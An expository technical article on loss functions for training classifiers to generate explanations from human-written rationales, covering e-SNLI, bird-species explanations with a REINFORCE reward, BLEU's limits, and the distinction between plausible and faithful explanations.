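# Training Classifiers to Generate Explanations from Human-Written Rationales: Loss Functions and Evidence of Faithfulness

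## What it means to train a classifier on human explanations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It might sort bird photographs by species, or product reviews by star rating. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Nobody can tell from those weights why the network made a particular decision. Since at least 2016, researchers have tried to address this by training networks to generate explanations in words. People write explanations for a set of training examples, and the network learns to produce a label together with a similar explanation.

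Networks trained on human explanations can generate fluent explanations of their own. It is harder to tell whether those explanations describe what the classifier used or only resemble what a person would say about the same input. The answer depends largely on the loss function, the formula that measures the network's errors during training and so determines what it learns.

*e-SNLI* (2018), by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, is a dataset of sentence pairs with explanations written by crowdworkers. In one pair, the first sentence, called the premise, describes a child laughing in a yellow plastic swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her. The second, called the hypothesis, reads "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The classifier has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label is "neutral", and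 a crowdworker who knew the label wrote this explanation: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

The crowdworker's sentence is a gold rationale, a human-written text used as the training target for a generated explanation. It is also a free-text rationale, written in ordinary prose that can include words not in the input. An extractive rationale, or highlight, marks some of the input's own words, and here might mark "mother" and "daughter". Highlights work poorly for this pair because the reason for the label is missing from the premise, so there are no words to mark for it. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, concludes that for neutral pairs in e-SNLI only the free text really justifies the label.

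### What the loss penalises

To choose a label, the network computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the swing pair comes out at 0.7 for neutral, 0.2 for entailment and 0.1 for contradiction. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Here that is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If neutral had received only 0.1, the loss would have been 2.3. Writing *x* for the input and *y* for the gold label, the label loss is

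$$L_{\text{label}} = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Generating text is the same operation many times over. A generator produces one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and each step is a classification whose classes are the entire vocabulary. As Jurafsky and Martin explain in their textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, the cross-entropy at each step is the negative log probability of the correct next word. For a gold rationale with words $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the explanation loss adds up the steps:

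$$L_{\text{explanation}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x)$$

During training, the network predicts each word of the human rationale from the correct earlier words, a practice called teacher forcing. After "Child does not imply", it is trained to put probability on "daughter", even if it would have written something else on its own. The loss therefore rewards matching the rationale's exact wording. "The woman may not be her mother" also explains the label well, but the loss penalizes a generator that favors "The" as its first word, because the human rationale opens with "Child". Under teacher forcing, the network also never completes a sentence of its own, so the loss is never computed on a generated explanation.

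Adding the two losses gives the plain joint loss, which Liu, Yin and Wang (2018), in *Towards Explainable NLP*, take as their starting point:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{explanation}}$$

Many researchers weight the two terms, since a loss summed over eleven words can easily outweigh the loss for a single label. Weighting does not solve the main problem, which is that neither term measures whether the explanation matches the network's own prediction. The label loss compares class probabilities with the gold label, and the explanation loss compares word probabilities with the gold rationale. Suppose the network gets the swing pair wrong and predicts entailment. The explanation loss still trains it to write that "child" does not imply "daughter". A sentence arguing for entailment would match the prediction but have a higher loss. So when the classifier is wrong, the loss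 favours explanations that contradict its prediction.

A short piece of algebra makes the same point more generally. Let θ stand for the weights of the joint network, and take two separate copies of it, with weights *a* and *b*, one trained only on labels and the other only on rationales. Then

$$\min_{a} L_{\text{label}}(a) + \min_{b} L_{\text{explanation}}(b) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\,\big[L_{\text{label}}(\theta) + L_{\text{explanation}}(\theta)\big]$$

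Two separate copies of the network, one predicting the label and the other writing the explanation, can match or beat the joint network on the joint loss, even though the second has no access to anything the first did. A large enough single network could contain both copies. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) raises the possibility that a large model trained on both tasks might learn each equally well without relying on shared information. Liu and colleagues complain that explanations trained under the plain loss seem independent of the predictions.

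This argument concerns what the loss permits. In practice, the two tasks usually share an encoder, the part of the network that turns the input into numbers. Sharing it may well connect the tasks, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment. Some designs also feed the label to the generator, as Camburu and colleagues do by placing it in front of the explanation as an extra word. This word is the gold label in training and the predicted label at test time. Using the predicted label does connect the text to the prediction, but the word "neutral" carries no information about why the classifier chose it.

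### What people wrote, and what for

Gold text is not always an explanation. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe the human text in their datasets as justifications for the true label. The swing rationale fits that description, because the crowdworker saw both sentences and the label and then answered the question "why?".

Liu and colleagues instead collected reviews of electronic products from the website PCMag. Each long review comes with an overall rating and three short comments (one positive, one negative, one neutral), which they treated as gold explanations of the rating. The comments are summaries that list a laptop's merits and faults, for example, but don't explain how those add up to three and a half stars.

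In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of bird photographs. They stress that these descriptions were not collected to explain classifications. "This is a white bird with grey wings" is an accurate description, but it fits several species.

The explanation loss trains the network to imitate the text it is given. If that text describes rather than explains, a network that imitates it perfectly will only describe, so another part of the loss must push it to explain. Even proper justifications are limited, because their writers were explaining the right answer and knew nothing about the classifier that would later learn from them.

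### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They cite text generators trained on human explanations as a method that mainly produces plausibility, with no guarantee of faithfulness. They also think explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. For instance, a judge might read a model's explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend and mistake it for the model's real reasons.

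This could happen with the swing pair. Gururangan and colleagues, whose result Camburu and colleagues recount, found that a network shown only the hypothesis picks the right label 67% of the time. Certain words hint at the label. For example, "friends" and "old" often appear in neutral hypotheses. A classifier could call the swing pair neutral because of a cue like this, then write that child does not imply daughter. The explanation would be correct and convincing, but false as an account of the classifier, which never compared the two sentences.

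If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, better gold rationales would not solve this. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, people cannot supply training targets for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also oppose using gold labels in faithfulness tests, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Because any explanation simplifies, they call for measuring how faithful a method is, on which tasks and inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing.

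There is some direct evidence that human reasons and model reasons differ. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) measured how models behaved when given only the words that people had highlighted, or everything except those words. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" down on it in the hypothesis, and those two words are enough for a person to decide. The probability of the model's original prediction fell by 0.998 when it was given only those words, and by 0.999 when it was given everything else. The prediction therefore depended on those words, but also on others that a person would not think to mention. On five of six datasets, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, than for much simpler classifiers. The same test cannot be used on free-text explanations,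 because they are not a part of the input that an experimenter can keep or delete.

Plausibility and faithfulness may still be correlated, but two recent studies found different results. *ICE* (2026) compared automatically extracted highlights on e-SNLI with human ones and found no correlation between agreement with people and measured faithfulness (the absolute value was below 0.04 for each of three language models). *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models edit an input to change their own prediction. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits were also closer to human rationales. However, model size could be improving both, in which case the association gives little reason to trust a particular explanation because it reads well.

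### What BLEU measures

Most researchers who train on human-written rationales have evaluated the generated explanations by their overlap with human text. The usual score is BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts how many of the generated text's sequences of one to four words also appear in a human reference.

BLEU is a poor measure of the plausibility of free-text explanations. Camburu and colleagues scored crowdworkers' explanations of the same pair against one another and got a BLEU score of 22.51. Their joint model scored 22.40, but when they checked its explanations by hand, only about a third of those with a correct label were correct. People explain the same thing in many ways, and Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that when a dataset has only one reference explanation, a model loses points for giving a different good one.

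*e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explaining answers to questions about images, compared ten automatic metrics with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. The rank correlation between BLEU and the ratings was 0.216 overall (1 would be perfect agreement) and 0.139 on the part built from e-SNLI. On a set of questions about film scenes, there was no significant correlation. Newer metrics did slightly better, and the best reached 0.293.

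Word overlap can work as a measure of quality, but only when there are few correct ways to write an explanation. *GLUCOSE* (2020), a dataset of explanations for events in short stories, limits its writers to semi-structured rules and provides three references for each test case. On this dataset, BLEU's correlation with trained judges was 0.891.

None of this helps with faithfulness, because BLEU compares the model's text with what a person wrote and does not take the model's prediction into account. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the true label is A and the model predicts B, but BLEU is higher if the model's text argues for A. The plain joint loss has the same flaw, so a researcher who trains with that loss and evaluates with BLEU has no way of noticing the problem.

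Hase and colleagues instead measure simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's output, here with the help of an explanation. Today's language models do reasonably well on this measure. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), reading a model's explanation raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. However, observers can sometimes guess the label from the explanation alone because it gives the answer away, a problem called label leakage. Human explanations in e-SNLI almost always leak the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to guess the label from only the explanation, and it was right 96.83% of the time. Leakage does not make an explanation bad, but it makes the observer's success less informative, so Hase and colleagues built a score that adjusts for it.

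### Three links a loss can create

The natural way to fix the plain joint loss is to add a coupling term that compares the generated text with something other than the gold rationale, such as the gold label, the predicted label, or the input.

A loss term can tie the explanation to the gold label by rewarding sentences from which a reader, typically a second network, can recover that label. This favours sentences specific to the class, and it matters most when the human-written text is only descriptive. It adds less for e-SNLI, where the rationales already leak the label and a network that imitates them will learn to do the same. The explanation can still disagree with the classifier's prediction. If the gold label is neutral but the classifier predicts entailment, the term still rewards a sentence that argues for neutral.

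A loss term that links the explanation to the predicted label fixes that. When the classifier outputs entailment, the explanation has to support entailment, even though that label is wrong. But a generator could easily satisfy this term by writing "the premise implies the hypothesis" every time the classifier outputs entailment, which would match the prediction without explaining it.

An explanation can agree with the label and still be wrong about the input. *e-ViL* gives the example of a model that answers "surfing" and explains that a person is riding a wave, when the picture shows a dog on the surfboard. A link to the input can penalise this error, but it might check either that the explanation is true of the input or that it names the parts of the input on which the prediction depended. "Child does not imply daughter" is true of the swing pair whatever the classifier did. To test whether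 the prediction depended on that difference, one would have to replace "mother" with "woman" and "daughter" with "child" in the hypothesis and see whether the probability of neutral falls.

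## Rewarding sentences that identify the class in bird recognition

Hendricks and colleagues point out that the caption "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" fits a photograph of a western grebe but could also describe a Laysan albatross. They wanted a network that would mention the grebe's red eye, which distinguishes the two species. Their 2016 method adds a term to the training loss that rewards generated sentences for identifying the gold label.

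*Generating Visual Explanations* requires an explanation to be true of the particular photograph and to mention features that distinguish the species from others. A caption can meet only the first requirement, and a field guide's definition can meet only the second. For instance, a network that received only the species name described every downy woodpecker as having "a red spot on its head", including one whose photograph showed no spot. The full network mentioned the spot only when it was visible.

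### How the network writes a sentence

The system starts from a bird classifier designed by other researchers, which identifies the correct species in 84% of photographs. The classifier represents each photograph as 8,192 numbers, called image features, just before it computes the class scores. A separate generator writes the sentence from these features.

The generator has two stacked LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. The lower LSTM takes the previous word as input. The upper LSTM takes the lower one's output, the image features and a class vector, and outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The system samples a word from those probabilities, feeds it back into the lower LSTM, and repeats until it samples an end-of-sentence symbol.

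To make the class vectors, Hendricks and colleagues trained another LSTM to caption the photographs, then averaged its hidden states over all the training sentences for each species. The vector for cardinals therefore summarizes how people describe cardinals. The generator receives the vector for the true species during training and the vector for the classifier's predicted species at test time.

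This vector strongly affects the text. When Hendricks and colleagues paired a photograph of a cliff swallow with the vector for the painted bunting, a much more colourful bird, the network described "a red belly and a blue head", neither of which was in the photograph.

### A reward for naming the species

The loss has two terms. The relevance loss is the explanation loss from the previous section, with the image *I* and the class *C* as inputs, averaged over a batch of *N* examples:

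$$L_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_{0:t}, I, C)$$

The published formula omits the minus sign. The sign is needed because minimising the formula as printed would make the human sentences less likely.

The relevance loss works word by word, but what identifies a species is often a combination. Many birds are black and many have red eyes, while "an all black bird with a bright red eye" points to the bronzed cowbird. Hendricks and colleagues therefore let the generator sample a whole sentence $\tilde w$ and pass it to a sentence classifier, another LSTM that predicts the species from the words alone. The reward is the probability that this classifier gives to the true species:

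$$R_D(\tilde w) = p(C \mid \tilde w)$$

Training minimises the relevance loss minus the expected reward, with a weight λ:

$$L = L_R - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w \sim p(w \mid I, C)}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\big]$$

There is no label loss in this formula. The bird classifier arrives already trained, and only the generator's weights change.

Hendricks and colleagues trained the sentence classifier on the human sentences and froze it before training the generator. If the classifier had kept training alongside the generator, the two networks could have developed a private code in which, say, "pointy" stood for cowbird. Liu and colleagues later used a second classifier in a related way on product reviews, and other researchers have computed the reward with a simulator, a model used to predict the explained model's output.

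### Getting a gradient through a sampled sentence

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The reward term makes this calculation difficult. Computing the expected reward exactly would mean scoring every possible sentence, and a sampled word cannot change slightly, because the system picks either "red" or "black". Hendricks and colleagues avoid both problems by using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992.

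Write $p(\tilde w)$ for the generator's probability of producing sentence $\tilde w$. The expected reward is a sum over sentences:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_D] = \sum_{\tilde w} p(\tilde w)\, R_D(\tilde w)$$

The generator's weights affect $p(\tilde w)$ but not the reward for a given sentence, because the sentence classifier is frozen. The gradient is therefore $\sum R_D(\tilde w)\,\nabla p(\tilde w)$. By the chain rule $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, so we can replace $\nabla p$ with $p\,\nabla \log p$:

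$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R_D] = \sum_{\tilde w} p(\tilde w)\, R_D(\tilde w)\, \nabla \log p(\tilde w) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\, \nabla \log p(\tilde w)\big]$$

The right-hand side is again an average over the generator's own sentences, so a single sampled sentence gives an unbiased estimate of it. The gradient for a training step is then

$$\nabla L_R - \lambda\, R_D(\tilde w)\, \nabla \log p(\tilde w)$$

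In effect, the generator trains on its own sentence as if a person had written it, and the sentence is weighted by how well it identifies the species. Unlike teacher forcing, this computes a loss on generated text.

Suppose the generator could produce only two sentences for a photograph of a bronzed cowbird. The first, "this is a black bird", has probability 0.9 and earns a reward of 0.02. The second, "this is a black bird with a red eye", has probability 0.1 and earns a reward of 0.6. The expected reward is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078.

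Let *z* be the generator's score for the red-eye sentence minus its score for the vague one. Under softmax, raising *z* changes the log probability of the red-eye sentence at a rate of 0.9 and that of the vague sentence at a rate of −0.1. Sampling the vague sentence therefore contributes 0.02 × (−0.1) = −0.002 to the gradient of the reward, and sampling the red-eye sentence contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The average is

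$$0.9 \times (-0.002) + 0.1 \times 0.54 = 0.0522$$

This is positive, so training raises *z*. With λ = 1, a step of size 1 on the reward term alone would increase the probability of the red-eye sentence from 0.100 to about 0.105.

Nine samples out of ten push slightly the wrong way, because even the vague sentence earns some reward. The tenth makes up for them with a push 270 times as large. This makes the estimate noisy, and it also means that the reward cannot promote a sentence that the generator never samples. Some people have to mention the red eye in the training sentences before the generator is likely to try it. (Hendricks and colleagues note that not everyone did.)

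The relevance loss may also work against the reward. If the human sentence for this photograph is the vague one, that loss pushes *z* down at a rate of 0.1, and λ would have to exceed about 1.9 for the reward to outweigh it.

### What the reward changed

The experiments used the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Hendricks and colleagues report five human-written sentences for each photograph, but *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-grained Visual Descriptions* (2016), which introduced the sentences, reports ten.

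They varied the generator's inputs and trained it with and without the reward. CIDEr measures overlap with the human sentences for the same photograph and gives extra weight to rare phrases. For the class rank, they compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species, ordered the species by similarity, and recorded the position of the true species, so lower is better. For 91 photographs, two experienced bird watchers also ranked sentences from five of the models by how well they explained the species.

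| Generator's input | Reward | CIDEr | Class rank (1–200) | Expert rank (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | No | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Class | No | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Image and class | No | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Image | Yes | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Class | Yes | 51.7 | 15.5 | not ranked |
| Image and class | Yes | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

Adding the reward to the image-only model raised its CIDEr score from 42.0 to 51.9, while adding the class vector raised it only to 44.7. The reward's larger effect is a little surprising, since the reward never compares a sentence with the human sentences for that photograph. However, the class-only model with the reward scored 51.7 without receiving a photograph, so much of the gain may come from using words typical of the species rather than from describing the individual bird more accurately.

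The bird watchers ranked the full model first and the image-only model with the reward last, below even the plain captioner. I would not put much weight on this order. Random rankings of the five sentences would give each model an average rank of 3, with a standard error of about 0.15 over 91 photographs, and every model's average is within 0.22 of 3. The class-only model came second, so the experts evidently sometimes preferred sentences written without the photograph.

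In another test, five crowdworkers read a sentence and chose which of two photographs it described. At least four of the five chose correctly for 56% of the full model's explanations and 52% of the plain captions, a difference of about eight photographs out of 200.

### Optimising against a frozen classifier

The sentence classifier named the right species for 22% of human-written sentences that it had not trained on. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the sentences do contain information about species, but most do not identify a single one. The classifier named the right species for 22.32% of sentences from the plain captioner, which was trained only to imitate human sentences, and for 59.13% of sentences from the full model.

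The generated sentences identify birds much better than the human sentences used to train the generator, and part of this improvement could be genuine. The crowdworkers who wrote the descriptions did not know the species and were told not to name it even if they recognised it. They had no particular reason to pick out the distinguishing marks. The generator receives a predicted species that is usually right, and its training rewards it for mentioning those marks.

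The rest could come from exploiting the sentence classifier's mistakes. If the phrase "orange beak" raises the probability of some species, the reward favours that phrase whether or not the beak in the photograph is orange. Hendricks and colleagues decline to use the sentence classifier as an evaluation metric because some of their models were trained to raise its accuracy. The class rank is a partial check, since it does not involve that classifier, and it improved by four to five places when they added the reward to either model with image input. Some of the gain is therefore real, though the class rank relies on human sentences from the same collection and does not check sentences against the photograph either.

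The same problem occurs in current image captioning. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) rewards a caption according to how often a language model that cannot see the image can answer multiple-choice questions from it. The questions cover many details of the image, while the bird reward in effect depends only on the species, so a false detail is more likely to lower the reward in *CapRL++*. Captions can still grow long to cover more possible answers, so the paper adds a length term that begins to fall at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reaches zero at 3,072.

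### When the classifier is wrong

The reward uses the true species, so it doesn't directly reward sentences for matching the classifier's prediction. The class vector partly compensates for this because, in training, it always represents the same species that the reward uses. The generator therefore learns to write sentences that identify whichever species the vector represents, which at test time is the predicted species.

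When the classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, the generator described "a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak". Hendricks and colleagues observe that sentences for wrong predictions often mention features that the photograph shares with the predicted species. This is useful, but the loss does not guarantee it, because training never pairs a photograph with the wrong class vector. Their main measurements of class relevance exclude misclassified photographs, though they report the same trends with those included.

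More recent methods put the prediction into the loss. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a second classifier to reproduce the explained classifier's output from the generated explanation, while still using human explanations as target text. *WeNLEX* (2026), a method for chest X-rays, also replaces the true diagnosis with the classifier's prediction. In CAuSE, the second classifier receives the generator's scores for every word in the vocabulary, summed over all positions, rather than the finished sentence. This avoids sampling and therefore the need for REINFORCE, but a person reads only the chosen words, which may not carry the same information as the scores.

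### Checking each phrase against the photograph

The class vector and the reward both make the generator more likely to mention features typical of a species, even when the photograph doesn't show them. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, tried to fix this by checking each phrase against the image. They used the unchanged 2016 generator to sample 100 candidate sentences for each photograph. A set of rules then extracted phrases such as "red beak", and an existing model found the region of the photograph that best matched each phrase and scored the match.

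These scores are not comparable across body parts. A correct match for "yellow belly" may score much lower than one for "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. So they trained another network, the phrase-critic, to turn the phrases, regions and scores into a single score *S* for the sentence. Its training pairs a correct sentence with a copy containing altered attributes, such as "black head" for "red head", and uses the loss

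$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{correct}} + 1)$$

The loss is zero once the correct sentence scores at least one point higher. At test time, the system discards candidates to which the generator assigns low probability, such as a sentence that mentions a long neck twice, and outputs the highest-scoring candidate that remains.

Crowdworkers checked the results on 2,000 photographs. According to the paper's table, every phrase was correct in 61.97% of the sentences that the phrase-critic chose, compared with 52.10% of the generator's most probable candidates. (The running text gives 59.67% and 51.49%.) Choosing by the average matching score, without the phrase-critic, gave 49.85%. Nearly half of the original generator's sentences contained an error, which makes its 59% success with the sentence classifier less impressive.

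The accuracy of individual phrases rose only from 76.64% to 77.96%. Whole sentences improved much more, so the chosen sentences must have contained fewer phrases, or their errors must have been concentrated in fewer of them. The phrase-critic still made errors, such as accepting "red beak" for a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit.

The phrase-critic can also help explain why a bird is not some other species. The system takes phrases that describe a similar-looking species, finds the one that fits the photograph worst, and negates it. For a photograph of a crested auklet, the explanation is that the bird is not a red-faced cormorant because it lacks a long flat bill. The system doesn't test whether a long flat bill would have changed the bird classifier's prediction, though the explanation may correctly distinguish the two species.

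Sentences like these can still be useful. Hendricks, Rohrbach and colleagues report in *Generating visual explanations with natural language* (2021) that explanations from the combined system help people decide whether to accept an AI's decision. A person can compare the stated features with the photograph without knowing how the classifier works.

### Visible features and features the classifier used

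In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues distinguished justification, which shows how the visible evidence fits a prediction, from introspection, which describes how the model reached it. "Because it has red eyes" is a justification, while "because filter 2 has a high activation" is introspection. They chose justification because they thought it would be more useful to people who don't know how vision systems work. It would therefore be unfair to criticise them for failing at introspection, but their results do not show that the classifier used the red eyes. They could have tested this by recolouring the eyes and checking whether the predicted species changed.

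The human sentences create a further obstacle because the crowdworkers were instructed not to describe the background. If a classifier recognised grebes partly by the water around them, a generator trained on these sentences would have had few examples of how to mention the water.

Classifiers do seem to use such cues. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, choose explanatory phrases by their effect on a classifier's score, without training on human explanations. Let *f* be the image features, $g_c(f)$ the score for class *c*, and $v_t$ the direction in which the features would move to match phrase *t* more closely, according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The influence of the phrase is the change in the score after a small step ε in that direction:

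$$I_c(t) = g_c(f + \epsilon\, v_t) - g_c(f)$$

When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, the phrase "wetland habitat" had the most influence, and most training photographs of that heron show wetlands. Methods that matched phrases to the image by similarity produced "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which could apply to almost any bird.

This measure addresses faithfulness much more directly than the class reward or the phrase-critic, since it depends on the classifier being explained. But it is limited to 130 candidate phrases, and it relies on the assumption that CLIP's direction for "wetland habitat" corresponds to wetlands inside the classifier. Yamauchi and colleagues also evaluate the method with scores based on the same influence measure that selects its phrases, so part of its large lead over other methods comes from how it is scored. Removing the wetland from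 the jay's photograph and running the classifier again would be a more independent test.

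## Weighting label loss against explanation loss in sentence inference

Hendricks and colleagues started from an already trained bird classifier, so their loss had no label term. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier and an explanation generator together on e-SNLI, so they had to choose how to weight the two losses. Their first model, PredictAndExplain, was as accurate as a classifier trained only on labels, but most of its explanations were wrong even when its label was right.

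### How workers wrote the explanations

The sentence pairs come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs based on image captions. Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to explain the labels. Each worker saw a pair with its label, highlighted the words that mattered most, and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of those words.

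The highlighting rules depended on the label. For entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction, at least one in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, because a neutral hypothesis adds something the premise doesn't establish. The explanation also had to contain words the worker had not highlighted, since it was meant to show how the highlighted words were related. Workers were asked to write sentences that made sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women."

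Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three. Some workers took a shortcut and pasted both sentences into a template like "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched for these explanations automatically and collected replacements, which made up 11% of the dataset.

They then graded 1,000 random explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was 7.26% for neutral pairs, 9.38% for contradictions and 19.55% for entailments. Entailment is harder because a full explanation has to justify everything in the hypothesis that the premise doesn't state, and workers often justified only one part. An explanation that gave one of three required reasons scored a third of a point. A generator that imitated these workers perfectly would also have an error rate of about 10%.

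### One loss for the label and the text

PredictAndExplain encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately with a bidirectional LSTM, producing two vectors, *u* and *v*, of 4,096 numbers each. The network joins *u*, *v*, their absolute difference and their element-wise product into a feature vector *f*. A small classifier computes the label probabilities from *f*. A second LSTM, the generator, also receives *f* and generates the explanation one word at a time, starting with the label as its first word.

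That word is the classifier's prediction only at test time, so during training the explanation loss sends no gradient into the classifier's own layers and can affect the classifier only through the shared encoder that produces *f*. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), acknowledges that the generator has no access to the classifier's inner workings.

The loss has a single weight, α:

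$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{explanation}}$$

Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the highest label accuracy on the validation pairs, without considering the quality of the explanations. The chosen value, 0.6, gave an accuracy of 84.37%, compared with 84.30% for the same network without explanations.

A weight of 0.6 seems to favour the label, but it is far too small to offset the length of the explanation. Perplexity, a standard measure for language models, is the exponential of the average loss per word. PredictAndExplain had a test perplexity of 10.58, so its average loss was ln 10.58 ≈ 2.36 per word. A 15-word explanation therefore costs about 35.4 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones). If the label costs about 0.4 nats, which is plausible for a classifier of this accuracy, the weighted loss is

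$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 35.4 \approx 0.24 + 14.16$$

The text accounts for 98% of the total. The two terms would be equal only if α were about 0.989. Even at 0.9, the highest value Camburu and colleagues tried, the explanation term would be ten times as large as the label term.

However, a larger loss term does not necessarily have more influence on training, because weight updates depend on the gradient of the loss, not its size. Much of the explanation loss is unavoidable, since no generator can predict which of several good wordings a worker chose. Once the generator has learned what it can, this part of the loss stays large but does not push the weights in any consistent direction. Some of the explanation loss was avoidable, though, since a later model in the same paper reached a perplexity of 6.10, which would reduce the loss on a 15-word explanation to about 27 nats.

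The imbalance is much greater in current models that write long reasoning before a short answer. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) cites a training dataset where the reasoning averages 150 times the length of the answer. Standard training averages the loss over all words, so the answer contributes less than 1% of it. Perek and colleagues average the loss separately over the reasoning and the answer, and lower the weight on the reasoning from 1 to 0.5 as training proceeds. This raised the accuracy of three vision-language models by 0.15 to 2.4 percentage points on two benchmarks.

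The exact weights may matter less than averaging the loss separately within each part of the output. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a model to label prompts as safe or unsafe and to quote the phrases that make a prompt unsafe. They found that most of the benefit came from the separate averaging, and that changing the weights made little difference. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) has the network learn the weights during training instead of setting them by hand.

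Better loss weights can improve both the label and the explanation without connecting them. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) is a clear example. It adds a weighted rationale loss to the label loss, but the network produces the label and the rationale in separate runs, and a prefix in the input determines which one it produces. The rationales can help train the network, but it doesn't write a rationale when it predicts a label.

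### What PredictAndExplain learned

Over five training runs, PredictAndExplain averaged 83.96% label accuracy, and the same network without explanations averaged 84.01%. The standard deviations were about 0.25, so generating explanations had no clear effect on accuracy.

Camburu and colleagues then graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs. The classifier got 80 of the labels right, and 34.68% of the explanations for those 80 were correct. That share may be low partly because they had chosen the classifier purely for its label accuracy.

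The explanation loss changed the shared encoder. When Camburu and colleagues reused its sentence vectors for ten other language tasks, it did significantly better than the label-only encoder on four and worse on one. A control network that learned to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of an explanation did significantly worse on six tasks, so training the network to produce text does not by itself explain the small gains.

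Sharing an encoder did not make the explanations as accurate as the labels, though. On MultiNLI, a dataset with a wider range of written and spoken English, PredictAndExplain chose the right label 57.16% of the time without further training, compared with about a third for guessing. Among the correctly labelled cases in the first 100, only 1.92% of the explanations were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic. The classifier had therefore retained some useful way of choosing labels that the explanations did not convey.

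The label word helps the explanation agree with the prediction. In one test pair, three young men in hoods face a camera, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The gold label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral and explained that standing in the street doesn't mean posing.

But a generator can also ignore the label word. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) gives an e-SNLI example in which a model wrote the same explanation for "neutral" as for "contradiction". With an added training constraint, the model wrote an explanation that matched the label it was given.

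### Writing the explanation first

Camburu and colleagues also reversed the order in ExplainThenPredict. One network generates an explanation from the two sentences, without a label word. A separately trained network then predicts the label from the explanation alone. This is practical on e-SNLI because the human explanations almost always reveal the label.

They built two versions. The second adds attention, which lets the generator use individual words from both sentences as it writes, instead of relying on a fixed summary.

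| Model | Label accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Correct explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01 | – | – |
| PredictAndExplain | 83.96 | 10.58 | 34.68 |
| ExplainThenPredict, without attention | 81.59 | 8.95 | 49.80 |
| ExplainThenPredict, with attention | 81.71 | 6.10 | 64.27 |

The last column again covers only the correctly labelled cases among the first 100.

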